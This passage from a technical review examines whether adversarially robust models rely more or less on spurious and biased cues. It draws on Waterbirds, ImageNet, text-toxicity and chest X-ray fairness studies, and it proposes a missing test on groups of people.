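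(1 − 2/π) · σ² + ( √(2/π) · σ + ε‖θ‖ )²

where σ² is the average squared error on clean data. For an ℓ2 attack, ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights. For an ℓ∞ attack it is the sum of their absolute values. Training therefore favours weights that are small in the relevant sense, even if some of them belong to a spurious feature.

Suppose a core feature c determines the answer, and a spurious feature s always equals c in the training data. Linear models with weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) on (c, s) make identical predictions on that data. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can change the first model's output by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, because the attacker has to divide the perturbation between two features. Adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks therefore favors the model that uses the spurious feature. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change both outputs by ε, so neither model has an advantage.

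The result for ℓ∞ changes if the spurious feature is larger. If s is always 3c, a model can ignore c and give s a weight of 1/3, so an ℓ∞ attack can change its output by only ε/3. This model performs very well under attack, but it gives the wrong answer whenever s no longer equals 3c.

Moayeri and colleagues looked for the same effect in 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models: two ResNets, each trained at five values of ε for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. One test put objects on new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy dropped when the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the object's own class. The drop was larger than the standard model's for nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models. For a ResNet-50 trained on ℓ2 attacks with ε = 5, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

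Robust models did about as well on ImageNet-C as their ImageNet accuracy would suggest, but worse than it would suggest on ObjectNet. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur, which affect object and background alike, while ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual places and positions. Robust CLIP encoders also did worse than ordinary ones on photographs with misleading words attached.

Their Waterbirds experiment is the closest to fine-tuning. They froze each feature extractor and trained a new head to tell land birds from water birds, using data in which 95% of the birds appeared on the matching background. They measured how much less accurate the classifier was on mismatched backgrounds. This drop in accuracy was larger than with standard features for all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models, and it mostly grew with ε.

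This is good evidence about inherited features because every model had the same downstream data. But the result may partly reflect bird features the models had already learned from ImageNet. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that a standard ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% accuracy for the worst group once researchers retrained its last layer on the validation set. A leading method that trains the whole network reached 91%. The paper therefore advises against using Waterbirds as the main test of features from large-scale pretraining. Robust features may also lack some of the fine detail needed to identify a bird, which would leave the head more dependent on the background.

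Whether robustness increases reliance on a cue also depends on the data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analysed a linear classifier with a core and a spurious attribute, and varied how often the spurious attribute agreed with the label and how easy each attribute was to recognise.

When the correlation was moderate, training with small ℓ∞ perturbations often made the classifier more accurate on balanced test data. When the correlation was severe, this training helped only if the core attribute was easier to recognise, and reduced accuracy if the spurious attribute was easier. Training with ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently help. Wang and colleagues confirmed these patterns only on synthetic data with two features, because separability is hard to measure or control in real images.

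### Would robust features drop biased cues?

One reason to expect adversarially robust features to make models fairer is that some biased cues are faint. A hospital's scanner might leave a slight pattern in its images, and a model could use that pattern to guess which patients are likely to be ill. If the pattern changes each pixel by less than ε, adversarial training discourages the model from using it, because an attacker could add or remove it. The frozen features would then contain little of the pattern for a new head to use.

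Apparent gender is a much larger cue. A perturbation of 8/255 is about 3% of a pixel's range, while long dark hair against a light wall can change thousands of pixels by more than half their range. No permitted attack can change a face's apparent gender, so adversarial training doesn't train the model to treat the genders alike. The yellow square in the planted-bias experiments is also far too bright for such an attack to erase. In CelebA, robust training may even favour gender as a cue, because it is easier to see than an attribute such as eyebags. That is my extrapolation from the linear theory, and it needs testing on real faces.

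Robustness is more likely to improve fairness if the permitted input changes include changes to the biased cue. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019) applies this idea through a method similar to adversarial training, in which the attacker changes inputs along directions linked to a sensitive attribute. The model therefore has to make good predictions for hypothetical people who differ in that attribute.

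Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, tested a related idea on text. They trained classifiers to keep the same prediction when someone replaces words with similar ones, then measured differences in error rates between groups. Lower scores are fairer. In the last column, the permitted replacements also include pairs such as "he" and "she".

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Robust training | Robust training with gender pairs |
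|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, small convolutional network | 0.508 | 0.184 | 0.237 |
| Toxicity, BERT | 0.553 | 0.286 | 0.347 |
| Occupations, small convolutional network | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.104 |
| Occupations, BERT | 0.148 | 0.134 | 0.097 |

For occupations, where the groups are men and women, most of the improvement came from adding the gender pairs, which fits the argument that the perturbations must cover the cue. Adding them also lowered BERT's accuracy from 79.6% to 76.1%. Toxicity scores improved even without the pairs, and adding the pairs made the scores somewhat worse. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that this is because the pairs omit words for sexual orientation and non-binary gender, which the toxicity score also covers.

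Some of the toxicity gain may also come from flagging fewer comments. In the convolutional network, the part of the score that measures false positives fell from 0.197 to 0.005, and a classifier that flags almost nothing has almost no false positives for any group. These experiments concern social groups, but the robustness came from training on the task itself, so they don't show what a fine-tuned model would inherit.

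Even if robust features carried less information about a group, the performance gaps between groups might remain. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, trained several kinds of classifier on a frozen X-ray encoder. Features from its early layers revealed race least clearly but gave the largest gaps. Those features may have been worse at showing disease, and more so for some patients than for others. Removing information about a group guarantees very little unless all of it is removed, which would make the rates of positive predictions equal across groups.

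### The missing test on groups of people

A direct test would be to fine-tune a robust model and a standard model on the same data about people, then compare the gaps between groups. No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have done this. The Waterbirds experiment uses this design, but its groups are birds on different backgrounds. The face experiments use data about people but include no adversarially trained models.

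Such a test would need pairs of models matched in architecture and pretraining data, and it should cover both linear probing and full fine-tuning. It should also vary how strongly the group predicts the label, since the theory of Wang and colleagues suggests that robustness could help on one dataset and do harm on another. Comparing models with similar clean accuracy would help distinguish a change in the cues they use from a general loss of accuracy.

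It would also need many training runs. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) made paired comparisons of this kind between pretraining methods, none of which was adversarial training. When only the random seed of pretraining changed, the race difference in false positive rates typically varied by 1.3 percentage points over three runs. Even switching to race-balanced pretraining data changed that difference significantly in only 15 of 78 pairs, increasing it in seven and decreasing it in eight.
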